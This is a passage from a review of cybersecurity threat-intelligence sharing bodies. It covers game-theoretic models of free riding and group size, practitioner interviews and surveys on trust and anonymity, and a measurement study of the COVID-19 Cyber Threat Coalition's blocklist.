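If each member gains b = 1 from every other member's contribution and gives up c = 2 to contribute, sharing can last in a group of 5 only if members place a weight of at least 0.5 on future payoffs. In a group of 21, a weight of 0.1 is enough. Members give up the same amount to contribute in both groups, but one who stops contributing loses the future contributions of 20 others in the larger group and only 4 in the smaller. In a group of three, sharing brings no net gain, so it can't be sustained however much members value the future.

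In this model, cooperation gets easier as a group grows, but the practitioners whom Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed associated larger groups with less candour. One likely reason is that the model assumes every member immediately knows who defected. Five people in a room can tell who never speaks, but in a large body with anonymous reports, such as FS-ISAC, nobody can tell whether a silent bank is hiding something or has had little to report.

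Suppose instead that the others notice a defection only with probability a. The condition becomes

δ ≥ c / (c + a((n − 1)b − c)).

If a is 1, the required weight is the same as before. If a is 0, the required weight is 1, and nobody has a reason to share. A group of 21 that notices one defection in nine needs a weight of 0.5, the same as a group of 5 that notices every defection.

False accusations also hurt large groups. If a group shuts down whenever it suspects a cheat, and it wrongly suspects each honest member 1% of the time, a group of 5 will shut down over a false alarm about once in 20 rounds, and a group of 21 about once in 5. A large body therefore can't sensibly threaten to shut down over one suspected cheat. It does better to suspend the suspect, who loses just as much as in a shutdown, while the others carry on. The Cyber Threat Alliance makes this kind of threat by requiring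 members to contribute to keep their access.

Naghizadeh and Liu prove that firms can sustain nearly full sharing under imperfect monitoring if they care enough about the future. An outside rater, such as a government office or a research group, can make this possible by publishing its opinion of whether each firm has been open. The rater can make mistakes, provided it is right more often than wrong about both honest and dishonest firms. In their two-firm example, a bad rating for one firm lowers its future rewards and raises the other's, so the two are never punished at the same time.

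Without a rater, the firms can tell one another what they have noticed. This requires at least three firms, and what a firm reports about the others must not affect its own reward, so that it has no reason to lie. But the proof doesn't establish how patient the firms must be, and it assumes that monitoring is free. In practice, a rater would have to discover break-ins that a company was trying to hide, which is expensive and sometimes impossible.

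Free riding need not destroy a group, though. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) presents a model, not specific to cybersecurity, in which some members of a group pay for information about a common danger and share it. Buyers and free riders coexisted. When the risk was low, buyers earned less than the free riders who relied on them, so they in effect gave up earnings to help the group succeed. At higher risk, under some of the model's assumptions, buyers earned more than free riders. By analogy, a sharing body with many silent members could last for years if enough other members need the information badly enough to gather it.

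### Counting contributions and judging them

The simplest way to make contributions visible is to count them. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) objects that a member can raise its count with little effort. Security tools produce huge numbers of raw alerts, and a member can forward these without checking or explaining them. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a member that sends only stale indicators. It is not a free rider in the usual sense, but it adds little that anyone can use. In the game above, such a member puts in less than c, gives the others less than b, and still looks like a cooperator.

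Al-Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring each contribution on four qualities:

- correctness, meaning whether the description is true, for instance whether a file really belongs to the family of malicious software named on its label;
- relevance, meaning whether the threat matters to the other members;
- utility, meaning how much the details help in recognising an attack;
- uniqueness, meaning how far the contribution differs from what members already have.

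An assessor compares each contribution with a trusted reference collection. If a contribution isn't in the collection, a machine-learning program predicts the right answer from similar items in it. The assessor combines the results into one weighted score for each member. The researchers tested this on the labels that antivirus companies had given to malicious files on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many companies' products. Compared with a simple count, the scores let them identify contributors of low-quality material.

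Such scores work poorly for new kinds of attack, where sharing matters most. A report of a new attack cannot be checked against a reference collection, and a program trained on older attacks may mark it wrong. Eye Security's early warning, which misidentified the SharePoint flaws, might have lost points for correctness. Someone must also choose the weights. A hospital and a bank would rate the relevance of the same indicator differently, and a member that knows the weights can tailor its submissions to them. A company's account of how an intruder got past its staff is also much harder to grade than a file label, so the method will work better for indicators than for the frank reports that members are most tempted to withhold.

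### Making members share

Laube explains in *Cyber Risk Information Sharing with Authorities* that self-interested defenders often share less information than would be best for society, which can lead regulators to make sharing compulsory. Many European laws require organisations to report to an authority, which can then advise others. Firms then report to a single recipient instead of exchanging information with one another, so they no longer have to worry about what each rival might do with the report.

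However, the authority can't see what a firm leaves out. Naghizadeh and Liu summarise a 2015 model by Laube and Rainer Böhme in which an authority audits firms and punishes those that fail to report breaches. Such enforcement benefits society only under certain conditions, including that the firms' security is highly interdependent and disclosure costs them little. Firms have the most reason to hide breaches when disclosure is expensive, which is also when forcing them to report does the most harm.

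*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) extends the argument with a model of banks that try to detect money laundering. Each bank trains a detection program on its own transactions and sends what the program has learned, but not the transactions, to a coordinator who merges the results. Honest reporting costs a bank money because it leads to investigations, may reveal the bank's methods to competitors, and annoys customers whose accounts are frozen, some of whom move to a less vigilant bank. The banks therefore understate the risks they see. If competition is fierce enough, the merged program performs worse than a program each bank trained honestly on its own, and everyone would have been better off without sharing.

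In Ni and colleagues' simulations, compulsory sharing without rewards achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, barely more than the 54% achieved with no sharing. A credit system reached 87%. The credit system scores each bank's estimates against what investigators later confirm, using a formula that gives honest estimates the highest expected score.

The title of Ni and colleagues' paper overstates what they prove. They prove that voluntary sharing without rewards can be worse than no sharing. For compulsory sharing, they treat reports as fully informative and show only that the costs of compulsion can make it worse than sharing with credits. They also assume that extreme competition makes reports nearly worthless, instead of deriving this from the banks' behaviour. Their simulations use artificial data. Ni and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies to ISACs, but the credits depend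 on someone eventually confirming the truth, which is feasible for a suspicious internet address but much less so for a company's statement that it has had no break-ins this year.

Their model predicts that firms with plenty of good data of their own are likely to leave a group unless it rewards them, because they gain least from membership. Each departure makes membership worth less to the rest, so more of them leave. A body can therefore grow while losing its best-informed members. Ni and colleagues also find that what a firm adds to detection depends on how much business it does with the other members, not on its size. This is a reason to doubt fee scales that admit the largest firms to an inner circle, as FS-ISAC's does, since a mid-sized payment company might see more than a large insurer.

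### What leaks do to the best size

So far, group size has mattered because it affects benefits and monitoring. Leaks are a separate reason to limit size, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that reason can be. The example below uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of these papers.

Suppose that each member has a probability q of knowing the thing that would expose a particular attack. The chance that at least one of n members knows it is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which climbs quickly at first and then flattens. Suppose that each member also has a probability p of leaking what the group shares, so that the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If exposing the attack is worth V and a leak costs D, the net value of the group is

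V(1 − (1 − q)^n) − D(1 − (1 − p)^n).

In a simple model, each member independently has a probability q of supplying a piece of knowledge worth V and a probability p of causing a leak that does damage D. A group of n should admit one more member as long as Vq(1 − q)^n is greater than Dp(1 − p)^n. The left side is the expected value of knowledge that only the newcomer would supply, and the right side is the expected damage from a leak that only the newcomer would cause. With q = 0.1, p = 0.005 and V = 1, the best group size is 30 if D = 1 and 7 if D = 10.

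| Members | Chance that someone knows | Chance of a leak | Net value if a leak costs 1 | Net value if a leak costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | 3% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 13 | 75% | 6% | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 96% | 14% | 0.82 | −0.44 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 39% | 0.61 | −2.94 |

Most organisations have both routine information, such as lists of attackers' addresses, and sensitive information, such as accounts of their own weaknesses. If an undivided group shared both kinds, its best size would be 13 members, and its total value would be about 0.8. It could do just as well by growing to 30 members and sharing only routine information. The larger group resembles the large bodies that practitioners describe, whose members share mostly routine information. In this example, that outcome doesn't require anyone to become less trustworthy or more suspicious.

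A nested arrangement does better than both. If thirty members share the routine material and seven of them also share the sensitive material among themselves, the total rises to about 1.0. The theoretical case for tiers is that no single group size suits every kind of information, so a body should choose the audience separately for each kind. Colour labels and MISP's sharing groups let a sender do this item by item. The inner group can also remove the victim's name and pass the lesson on to the wider group, so that a leak would no longer be harmful.

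The calculation makes small groups look better than they are because V counts only what members gain. Mohaisen and colleagues point out that attackers can use an uninformed outsider's computer to reach the trusted members. The calculation also makes large groups look better than they are, because it adds up gains and losses for the whole group. The harm from a leak falls mainly on the sender, who would therefore prefer a smaller audience than the group as a whole would choose.

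Tiers also have a drawback that the sum leaves out. Members of a good inner circle already get much of what they need from one another, so they lose less if the wider group cuts them off. In the repeated game, this weakens the threat that kept them contributing to the wider group. Like the well-informed banks in Ni and colleagues' model, they have little reason to stay. If the inner circle passes nothing outwards, the wider body could slowly lose its members.

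### Overlap and vetting

The example also assumes that each member's knowledge is independent of the others', which is unlikely in a group of similar firms that face the same attackers. Suppose an industry offers only ten distinct views of what attackers are doing, so that each member after the tenth adds a risk of leaks but no new knowledge. The best size for routine information then falls from 30 to 10, while the best size for sensitive information stays at 7, since seven well-chosen members don't duplicate one another. This is an argument for diverse membership, because a recruit from a different industry might be worth more than ten more from the same one.

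This assumes that the organisers can tell who duplicates whom. If members come in identical pairs and the group has to take both, it needs more members to learn the same amount. The best size for routine information then rises to 50, and the group's value falls from about 0.82 to 0.71. Overlap therefore lowers a group's value but doesn't always call for a smaller group. Naghizadeh and Liu's model gives a related result. When members' information overlaps, full sharing may no longer be best for the group, because the last firms to share can bear a cost greater than the value they add.

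If vetting cuts each member's chance of leaking from 0.005 to 0.001, the best group size for sensitive information rises from 7 to 23, and the group's net value rises from 0.18 to 0.68. For routine information, the best size rises only from 30 to 45, and net value rises by about 0.13. Vetting is therefore most valuable where leaks do the most harm, so a body with limited staff should focus on vetting its inner tier.

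But the method of vetting can undo some of the gain. Groups that rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers tend to recruit people who already know one another, often from similar jobs. That probably lowers the risk of leaks but increases the overlap. Some groups require the people vouching to work for different employers, which helps a little with both.

Vetting also has to catch dishonest members as well as careless ones. In the general model of costly information, members who passed on false information did more damage when they were connected to many others. A dishonest member of an inner tier has many connections, as does a compromised account at the body that runs the exchange.

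### What the models can't settle without data

The sizes of 7 and 30 depend on the chosen values of p, q, V and D, so they are not recommendations. Changing D alone changed the size by a factor of four. Estimating these values for a real body would require a record of leaks, including untraced ones, and an estimate of what the attacks prevented by sharing would have cost, which few organisations can give.

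The models also treat as fixed some things that may change with group size. The leak example assumes that each member contributes what it knows whether the group has 7 members or 100. If people say less in front of a larger audience, q falls as n rises, and the best group is smaller than the formula gives. The repeated game takes b and c as given, but a company's lawyers may think disclosure is riskier when the recipients include strangers. The direction of these effects is plausible, but the models cannot show how large they are or whether good rules can remove them.

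Gordon and colleagues called for rigorous studies of how sharing organisations are built and how much their members share at the end of their 2003 paper, and Gal-Or and Ghose repeated the call in 2005. Böhme and Laube (2017) surveyed the field in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* and found that many theoretical works assume that sharing is beneficial and that empirical checks are often missing. Overlap is probably the easiest quantity in the leak example to measure, because anyone with access to two members' indicators can count how many appear in both.

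## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

The economic models have to make an assumption about whether people share less when the audience is larger. Several researchers have instead asked the people who decide what to share. Most of these studies are small and rely on volunteers, but together they cover the United States, Switzerland, Britain and much of the European Union.

### Trust in both directions

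Sedenberg and Dempsey based their account of trust on 16 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings set topics but can follow up on whatever the other person raises. In their account, senders fear that their information will be misused, and recipients doubt the quality of what they receive. Where a body also depended on reciprocity, members had to trust one another to contribute information of roughly equal value.

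These kinds of trust call for different rules. Vetting members mainly reassures senders, checking each submission reassures recipients, and requiring a minimum contribution reassures members who worry about free riders. A body that vets its members carefully can still disappoint them if nobody checks what they post.

The same two worries appear in Britain. The International Information Sharing Conference's *International Collaboration* (2017), a set of slides about the government-backed exchange CiSP, says the obstacles to sharing include not knowing whom to trust with information and not knowing whose information to trust.

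For *Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing* (2010), a study for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Robinson and Disley interviewed nine experts and asked security professionals to score 23 incentives and 24 obstacles in an online survey. Participants at a workshop in Brussels then discussed the results and ranked them again. Poor-quality information, the risk to a company's reputation, and poor management of the group ranked as the top three obstacles. Fear of leaks and fear of legal action ranked in the middle. Worries about competition law and freedom-of-information requests, which take up a good deal of the literature, ranked low. Robinson and Disley reached only a limited number of experts from a handful of countries, and they don't claim that the ranking holds for every exchange.

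Trust ranked only in the middle of their list of incentives, below saving money and getting useful information. This seems to conflict with Sedenberg and Dempsey's finding, but the workshop participants explained that they saw many of the other incentives as "enablers" of cost savings. On this view, a company joins an exchange to spend its security budget better, and trust is a condition for that rather than a reason to join.

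### Knowing the person

ENISA's *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)* draws on interviews and consultations covering 17 EU countries. In every interview, the experts named personal relations as the most important part of building trust. They considered face-to-face meetings the most efficient way to exchange information, ahead of web portals and encrypted email. ENISA therefore advises organisers not to neglect social activities such as drinks, dinners and sightseeing.

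Sedenberg and Dempsey heard much the same about FS-ISAC's early years. Many of its founding banks were in New York, and their security staff already knew one another. The centre later brought in law enforcement officials gradually, starting with people members already knew.

One of Robinson and Disley's interviewees belonged to an information exchange that admitted people only by invitation, after an existing member had proposed them, and expelled anyone who stopped attending. It limited membership to skilled security managers, who had a gentlemen's agreement not to use what they heard for commercial purposes. Participants in the study generally preferred technical staff to people from sales or marketing, whom they expected to think about business first.

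The drawback is that members trust individuals rather than their employers. Experts told ENISA that exchanges struggle when a trusted member changes jobs, and that many were discussing how to extend trust to people nobody knows yet. They suggested other ways to earn trust, such as sending useful reports on time and always having the same person represent a company. These take months, so if a newcomer reports an attack in its first week, the report is likely to get less attention than it deserves.

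### Sharing with the state

Several of Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees said they hesitated to share information with any US agency, whatever its formal rules, after Edward Snowden disclosed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance programmes in 2013. They felt a general unease and feared bad publicity if the sharing became known. A federal employee who worked on information sharing told the researchers, "We are battling a lot of perception." Companies subject to European rules also worried that sending data to the US government would break EU privacy law.

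None of the 16 interviewees had noticed more sharing since the 2015 Act passed, and several security professionals had never heard of it. The law was only about two years old at the time, and 16 people could easily miss a gradual change. Still, Sedenberg and Dempsey's explanation is plausible, because the Act protects companies from lawsuits but does not help those that fear embarrassment.

Practitioners also complain that they get little back. Curtis Simpson, head of security at Armis, told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that he gave the FBI data for years without getting confirmation or feedback, and that the information it sent him was too generic to use. He thought federal agencies had become more open since CISA was created in 2018.

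Companies still see some benefit in working with the state. Robinson and Disley's participants valued access to information that only governments have, and ranked it as an incentive of medium importance. But sharing becomes harder when officials are present to hear what companies say, so some European exchanges keep the police in an outer ring or invite them only when members agree. In the United States, Sedenberg and Dempsey concluded that sharing between companies and agencies worked best informally, between people who already knew each other. New companies have difficulty building these relationships, and laws cannot create them.

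### A survey inside the Swiss exchange

The interviews show what practitioners think matters, but not whether those who trust more also share more. The best evidence on that question comes from Switzerland. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of the closed user group of the national exchange, MELANI-net, conducted between October and December 2017. The group's members are senior security managers from government and from industries such as banking, energy and health. They go through government background checks before joining, and no law requires them to share. Of the 424 members, 262 (62%) replied.

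Members rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they often shared their experience, documents and expertise with the exchange. The average was 2.68, slightly below the neutral midpoint. When asked how often they commented on reports that others had posted, their average answer was between "rarely" (less than 10% of the time) and "occasionally" (about 30%). Yet the same members rated the usefulness of sharing at 4.1 out of 5 on average.

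Mermoud and colleagues then looked for beliefs associated with more sharing, controlling for age, education, industry and length of membership. The table gives the results for sharing frequency as the change in a member's score for each one-point rise in a belief, both on scales of 1 to 5.

| What the member believes | Sharing own information | Commenting on others' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' knowledge is reliable and useful | +0.30 | No clear link |
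| Sharing will bring pay, bonuses or job security | +0.24 | No clear link |
| Sharing will bring help in return | +0.22 | More often |
| Sharing takes too much time and effort | −0.23 | Less often |
| Sharing reduces security risks | No clear link | More often |
| Sharing improves one's reputation in the group | No clear link | No clear link |

These effects are modest. Members' trust scores typically differed from the average by about half a point, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.16 in frequency. Beliefs about effort are the only ones clearly linked to both kinds of sharing in every version of the analysis. This is the most practical finding because an exchange can shorten a form more easily than it can change how much its members trust one another.

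Expecting a reward was associated with more sharing among members with average confidence in their colleagues' knowledge, but the estimated link disappeared once that confidence was about 0.6 points above average. Members who expect to learn something useful apparently don't need a reward to share.

However, this survey measured only the recipient's trust, by asking whether colleagues' knowledge was sound. The researchers also included a statement that colleagues would not take advantage of shared information, but dropped it because the answers did not fit with the rest of the scale. The survey therefore supports the half of Sedenberg and Dempsey's finding that concerns recipients, but does not test the sender's fear of misuse.

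There are other reasons for caution. Only 188 members, or 44% of the exchange, answered enough questions for the main analysis. The link between expecting help in return and sharing one's own information became statistically significant only after the researchers added interactions between trust and the other beliefs to their model. Since they questioned everyone once, they can't tell whether trust leads to sharing or the reverse. Mermoud and colleagues acknowledge this and call for controlled experiments.

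### Large groups and mixed groups

Sedenberg and Dempsey's claim that larger groups share less sensitive material comes mainly from interviewees' comments about small, vetted groups of individuals. One interviewee said that growth puts "more fingers in the pie". Members may no longer know who receives their information, and leaks become more likely. The interviewee described what may happen as a group grows, but Sedenberg and Dempsey present it as a clear trade-off and don't report how many of the 16 interviewees agreed. They also point to the eight large banks that formed their own circle within FS-ISAC, but those banks may have wanted closer cooperation for reasons other than the centre's size.

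Robinson and Disley's participants agreed that a large group can be a problem because its members have fewer interests in common and are less likely to build trusting relationships. But they ranked size as an obstacle of medium importance, below poor information and poor management, and they didn't consider diversity among members an important obstacle.

That last answer bears on whether a varied membership makes people less open, and it seems to contradict the experience of the Massachusetts group in which skilled members lost confidence in less skilled ones. The difference may be that the answer concerns a mix of industries, while the Massachusetts group had a mix of skill levels. Security managers from a bank and a power company can be equally competent, and each can expect the other to handle a report properly. If that explains the difference, organisers should worry less about mixing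 industries than about mixing levels of skill. Robinson and Disley don't break diversity down in this way, so this is only one reading of their result.

*Trust and Collaboration to Enhance Cybersecurity* (Huang, Pearlson and Madnick, 2017) reports similar results from a small American survey with 25 responses, mostly from people in companies' information security offices. Respondents whose firms already belonged to a sharing body rated broad membership as its most important feature, while those whose firms belonged to none put specialisation in one industry first. Members may come to value variety after joining, or firms that already value it may be more likely to join. With 25 responses divided between the two groups, a few different answers could have reversed these rankings.

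The Swiss exchange complicates the argument about size, because it has more than 400 members and they share classified information. According to Mermoud and colleagues, a member posts a notice of a threat on an internal message board and others reply briefly. Those who want the details then meet, always in person, perhaps over lunch or at a small industry event, and each decides whom to meet and how much to say. The whole membership thus works as a directory of vetted people, and the sensitive conversations take place among a few of them. Nobody has compared this exchange with a smaller one, so the survey can't show whether its members would say more on the message board if there were 40 of them.

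### What anonymity protects and what it costs

Leaving out senders' names is an obvious remedy if they fear embarrassment. Surevine's *Countering the Cyber Threat through Trusted and Secure Cross-Domain Collaboration* (2015) recommends removing identifying details at the moment of sharing. The company, which supplied the platform for CiSP, had found most organisations unwilling to share anything that revealed an earlier weakness in their defences, even within a closed system. In 2017, CiSP's promoters listed anonymity among its features. CiSP then had 3,750 organisations from more than 25 sectors, so few users could know everyone who would read their reports.

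Anonymity, however, makes it harder for recipients to judge a report's quality. A security manager who gets a warning from a named colleague at a large bank can consider how good that bank's analysts are and call with a question, but an unsigned warning leaves the manager with only the text. Members who report anonymously also don't risk their reputations by sending careless reports. Removing names reduces one of the three obstacles that Robinson and Disley's participants ranked highest, the risk to reputation, but worsens another, poor-quality information.

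Removing the sender's name from a report may not hide who sent it. In a country with two large ports, a report about a port's crane software narrows the source to one of two companies. Hiding the sender properly also means cutting technical details that the recipient often needs. *Privacy Principles for Sharing Cyber Security Data* (Fisk, Ardi and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness, and proposes "least disclosure" as one principle for handling it.

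Naming contributors can also encourage other members to share. On a conference panel reported by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, recalled that in the early days of FS-ISAC, banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged other banks from sharing. Once members "actually saw who was sharing, they shared more". This is one leader's memory of events many years earlier, and FS-ISAC was also making sharing easier at the time. But it fits the Swiss finding that people share more when they expect help in return, because a member can hardly return a favour to someone unknown.

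Another argument for naming contributors, that they want credit for their work, has less support. The Swiss survey found no clear link between sharing and the hope of a better reputation. Mermoud and colleagues suspect that their questions, which came from research on public online communities, were a poor fit for a confidential group.

There is little experimental evidence. Vance, Lowry and Wilson (2017), in *Using trust and anonymity to expand the use of anonymizing systems*, ran a free-simulation experiment, in which people use a system as they see fit instead of receiving different treatments. The results largely supported their model, in which people adopt an anonymising system more readily if they trust the information in it, think it safe to use, and believe that it hides identities. The experiment concerned willingness to use such a system, not what people would reveal in it.

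### A go-between who knows the name

The conflict eases if someone both sides trust knows who sent the report. The sender gives it to the host of the exchange under its own name. The host checks the report, asks questions, removes details that would identify the sender, and passes the rest on as its own. Recipients can then judge the host, whose earlier reports they have seen, instead of an unknown company. The host can take their questions back to the sender. It can also tell whether two similar warnings come from two victims or from one.

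Surevine points out that keeping the original digital signature on an anonymous report would reveal who wrote it, and that any edit would invalidate the signature. It therefore prefers that recipients verify the organisation that passes a report on, not the one that wrote it. CiSP's colour labels also let users restrict a report, since marking it red kept it between the company and the government.

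European exchanges seem to make the same trade-off in practice between checking reports and naming their authors. ENISA found that most of them check information before it goes to all members. Those that don't usually rely on a mailing list where everyone can see who wrote each message.

A good host does more than remove names. Robinson and Disley's interviewees who ran exchanges described taking out commercially sensitive material, controlling what reached the police, and reminding silent members that they were expected to share. A host can give these reminders privately because it sees who contributes, so it can notice free riding even when members can't see one another's names.

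Evidence from policing suggests that an intermediary can bring in reports that would otherwise never be made. *The Future of Crime Reporting* cites research by Crimestoppers, a British charity that passes anonymous tips to the police. The research suggests that 95% of people who contact the charity would not have gone to the police directly. The comparison is loose because these people are usually reporting someone else's crime, while a hacked company is reporting its own failure.

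The arrangement shifts the problem of trust to the host. One break-in at the host could expose every sender, and members must believe that the host will resist pressure from regulators. A government agency may suit members in Britain or Switzerland, but not the Americans who spoke to Sedenberg and Dempsey after the Snowden disclosures. Checking reports also takes skilled staff. Many experts interviewed for ENISA's study said that most exchanges had no dedicated team to analyse what members sent, and that the work grew quickly with the volume of reports.

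### Automated analysis

By 2026, ISACs were considering how much of that work to automate. At the panel where Anderson spoke, leaders of the health, finance and retail centres agreed that AI could lower the quality of the information they sent out. Pam Lindemoen, chief security officer of the retail and hospitality centre, feared that faster output would become noise, and that members who received worse information would stop trusting their centre.

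She was also concerned about the "chain of custody", the record of where a piece of information came from and who has handled it. This matters most where the host removes names. Members accept an unsigned report because they believe a competent person checked it against a known source. If a program merges several reports and rewrites them, the staff may no longer know which member made a given statement, or whether any member made it. Lindemoen said she had seen no product on the market that people trusted for this.

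Anderson was more optimistic. Her centre was looking into whether AI could send alerts faster and gather public information for its daily reports. Both tasks are relatively safe, because anyone can look up a public source again and someone has already written the alert. The National Council of ISACs, which she chairs, was considering a working group on responsible use of AI. The panellists described risks they expected, and none gave an example of members leaving over automated analysis.

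### Stated and actual sharing

Larger surveys are less informative than their size suggests. In 2015 the security company McAfee interviewed almost 500 professionals in many industries, according to its *The rise of cyber threat intelligence sharing*. FedScoop's *Industry eager to receive, hesitant to share cyber threat data* reports that only 42% took part in sharing, and that 97% of those found the information valuable. The 97% leaves out anyone who found the information worthless and stopped. McAfee also sells security products that use such information, so it had an interest in a favorable answer.

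The Paypers' *Only 42 percent of infosec pros use shared threat intelligence* reports that, among respondents whose companies did not share, 54% blamed corporate policy and 21% worried that someone could link the data to them or their employer. Anonymity would directly help those worried about being identified. It might also help some of those who blamed policy, since the people who wrote those policies may have had the same worry, but many security staff lack permission to share.

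SC Magazine's *Threat intelligence survey 43 percent only share info internally* (2015) describes another poll, which the security company AlienVault ran with more than 300 practitioners at a London trade show. About 81% wanted the government to share more with companies, but 43% said they told only their own colleagues about the threats they found.

By contrast, Ponemon Institute figures for 2018, cited in the Cybersecurity Dive article that quotes Simpson, show that almost as many organisations shared threat information (31%) as received it (36%). This is weak evidence against free riding, because a company that passes on one phishing address a year counts as sharing, as does one that describes its own break-in. The same article quotes a 2016 report by a committee of AFCEA, a defence and technology association, as saying that companies in ISACs try to withhold information or hide their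 identity.

People who volunteer for a study of sharing probably like sharing more than those who ignore the invitation, and they may remember sharing more than they did. The Swiss researchers were in the best position to check their respondents' answers, because every respondent used the same exchange, which had its own message board. But they had promised anonymity and sent the survey through an anonymised link, which may well have made the answers franker and also meant that nobody could compare a member's answers with that member's posts.

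## What measurements of running exchanges show

Some researchers have collected what exchanges distribute and checked it against outside records of attacks, rather than relying on members' accounts. Most of this work concerns feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators that a security team can load into its tools. The most detailed study of a sharing body examines an unusually open one that volunteers set up in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

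### A coalition that anyone could join

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition on 19 March 2020 as a Slack workspace. The coalition wanted to publish a free list of the domains criminals were using in fake websites and emails that exploited the pandemic, so that anyone could block them. Membership reached 1,500 within a week and passed 4,000 within three months. Organisers asked members to state their employer and job title but did not verify the answers. They vetted just over 100 volunteers by checking their social media profiles, then gave them access to private channels for more sensitive material.

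Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, describe how they joined the workspace openly as researchers and downloaded the coalition's blocklist from 31 March to 1 July 2020, at first daily and eventually every five minutes. This gave them 46,832 domains and the time at which most of them first appeared. They then compared the list with four outside records:

- VirusTotal, to see how many of its 84 domain scanners flagged each domain;
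- registration records, to see whether and when the companies that sell and administer domain names had shut a domain down;
- Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in major web browsers;
- DNSDB, a database of domain names that computers around the world have looked up, to find pandemic-related domains that the coalition had missed.

Very few members supplied data. The coalition collected members' indicators mainly through a closed group on AlienVault OTX, a threat-sharing platform. By July it had admitted 738 people to the group, but only 47 had contributed anything, and ten of those had made 90% of the contributions. The two most active contributors went through public records of new domains and website certificates on a fixed schedule. The group supplied 1.23% of the domains on the blocklist. Most of the rest came from security companies, including Symantec, Microsoft and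 Cofense.

Contributions elsewhere are almost as uneven. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) reports that in a large community using the MISP software, ten of 1,908 organisations had contributed two-thirds of the 39,639 records, while 1,423 had shared nothing with the whole community. The count excludes sharing with smaller groups, so some of those 1,423 may have shared that way.

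Free riding did the coalition less harm than the economic models would predict, because the coalition wanted outsiders to use its list. By May, more than 60,000 internet addresses had fetched it. The uneven contributions matter more for recruitment, since organisers kept urging members to bring in others, but the thousands who joined added little to the data.

### The check that kept members' findings out

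A body that accepts reports from strangers needs some way to catch mistakes. Volunteers at first checked each domain by hand, but the organisers soon automated most of the work. If at least ten VirusTotal scanners flagged a domain, it went on the list. A volunteer was supposed to look at domains flagged by five to nine scanners, an organiser told Krebs on Security (2020), though Bouwman and colleagues put the lower limit at four. The system dropped domains with fewer flags.

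Only 5.14% of the domains from the members' group reached the blocklist. Ten of the 84 scanners had to recognise a domain before it was listed, but only 23 of the 84 recognised more than 5% of the listed domains. Nearly half of the scanners that contributed much therefore had to know about a domain already, and a member who had just discovered a new fake website could not meet that requirement.

The check also reduced the share of pandemic-related domains on the list. Bouwman and colleagues searched the domain names for 370 pandemic-related keywords in 15 languages. Before 12 April, when the organisers cleared the list and moved to automated checks, the list was much shorter and up to 73% of its names matched. Afterwards the share stayed between 1.4% and 3.6%. Names containing "whatsapp" were more common than names containing any of the pandemic keywords. The clear-out removed 826 pandemic-related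 domains, and 474 of them never returned.

A keyword search misses websites that mention the pandemic only on the page, so these shares are minimums. In May, the researchers also visited 250 domains within four hours of listing. Five showed pandemic-related abuse, 21 showed other abuse and three looked legitimate. But 71% were already offline, so this check gives little evidence of what most of the domains had been used for.

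DNSDB gives an idea of how much the ten-scanner rule excluded. It contained about 3 million domain names with pandemic keywords from March to June 2020. How many of them count as malicious depends on how many scanners have to agree:

| VirusTotal scanners that flagged the domain | Pandemic-related domains |
|---|---|
| One or more | 188,305 |
| Two or more | 25,899 |
| Four to ten | 5,767 |
| Ten or more | 610 |

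The coalition listed 535 of the 610 domains that met its own standard, missing only 75. With a threshold of four scanners, it could have listed roughly ten times as many, but nobody knows how many of the extra domains were dangerous. Fortinet's scanner flagged most of the domains in the first row, and it may have flagged them because of little more than the keywords.

A looser list can include more legitimate sites. The researchers also visited 250 domains from a pandemic blocklist that the company DomainTools published. They found pandemic-related abuse on 6% of the sites, against 2% for the coalition's list, but 13% were legitimate, against 1%. One legitimate site belonged to a supplier of welding equipment in Wuhan. An organisation that automatically blocks every domain on such a list could cut itself off from real suppliers, so the coalition had good reason to be strict.

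### What the list added

A registrar, a registry or Google had acted on 58.4% of the domains on the coalition's list before the coalition listed them. For pandemic-related domains, which the coalition had set out to find, the figure was 25.1%. The coalition was therefore the first or only one of these to act on about four in ten domains overall and three in four pandemic-related ones.

Bouwman and colleagues take this as evidence that the coalition added the most value when it kept to its original purpose. That is true as a proportion, but the pandemic-related group is small. Three-quarters of its 1,229 domains is about 920, while the coalition was ahead or alone for roughly 19,500 domains on the whole list. So most of the extra protection came from the ordinary phishing that they describe as a loss of focus.

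The comparison also counts only some existing defences. Several VirusTotal scanners had already flagged almost every listed domain, so customers of the companies behind those scanners may already have been protected. Google Safe Browsing concentrates on phishing, malicious software and spam, so it might not block a shop selling useless masks even if Google had long known about the shop. The low figure for pandemic-related domains could therefore partly reflect what Google chooses to block.

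The clearest sign of practical value comes from Quad9, a free service that looks up internet addresses for its users and blocks malicious domains. Quad9 draws on at least 18 suppliers of threat information. Before it added the coalition's list in May 2020, it blocked as few as 30% of the listed domains. Afterwards it blocked nearly all of them.

### Checking the item or checking the sender

The coalition's check could only confirm what others already knew, and Al-Ibrahim and colleagues' scoring method has the same weakness. A body can avoid this by trusting the sender instead, as the coalition did for a few companies. Too few scanners recognised the domains that Cofense supplied, so the organisers lowered the threshold for Cofense and other trusted sources.

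A vetted group can extend that trust to every member and act on a report that no scanner confirms. The coalition could not, because it did not know who most of its members were. This drawback of openness rarely came up in the interviews. Practitioners worried that members of a large group would share less, but in the coalition even members who did share findings mostly failed to get them published.

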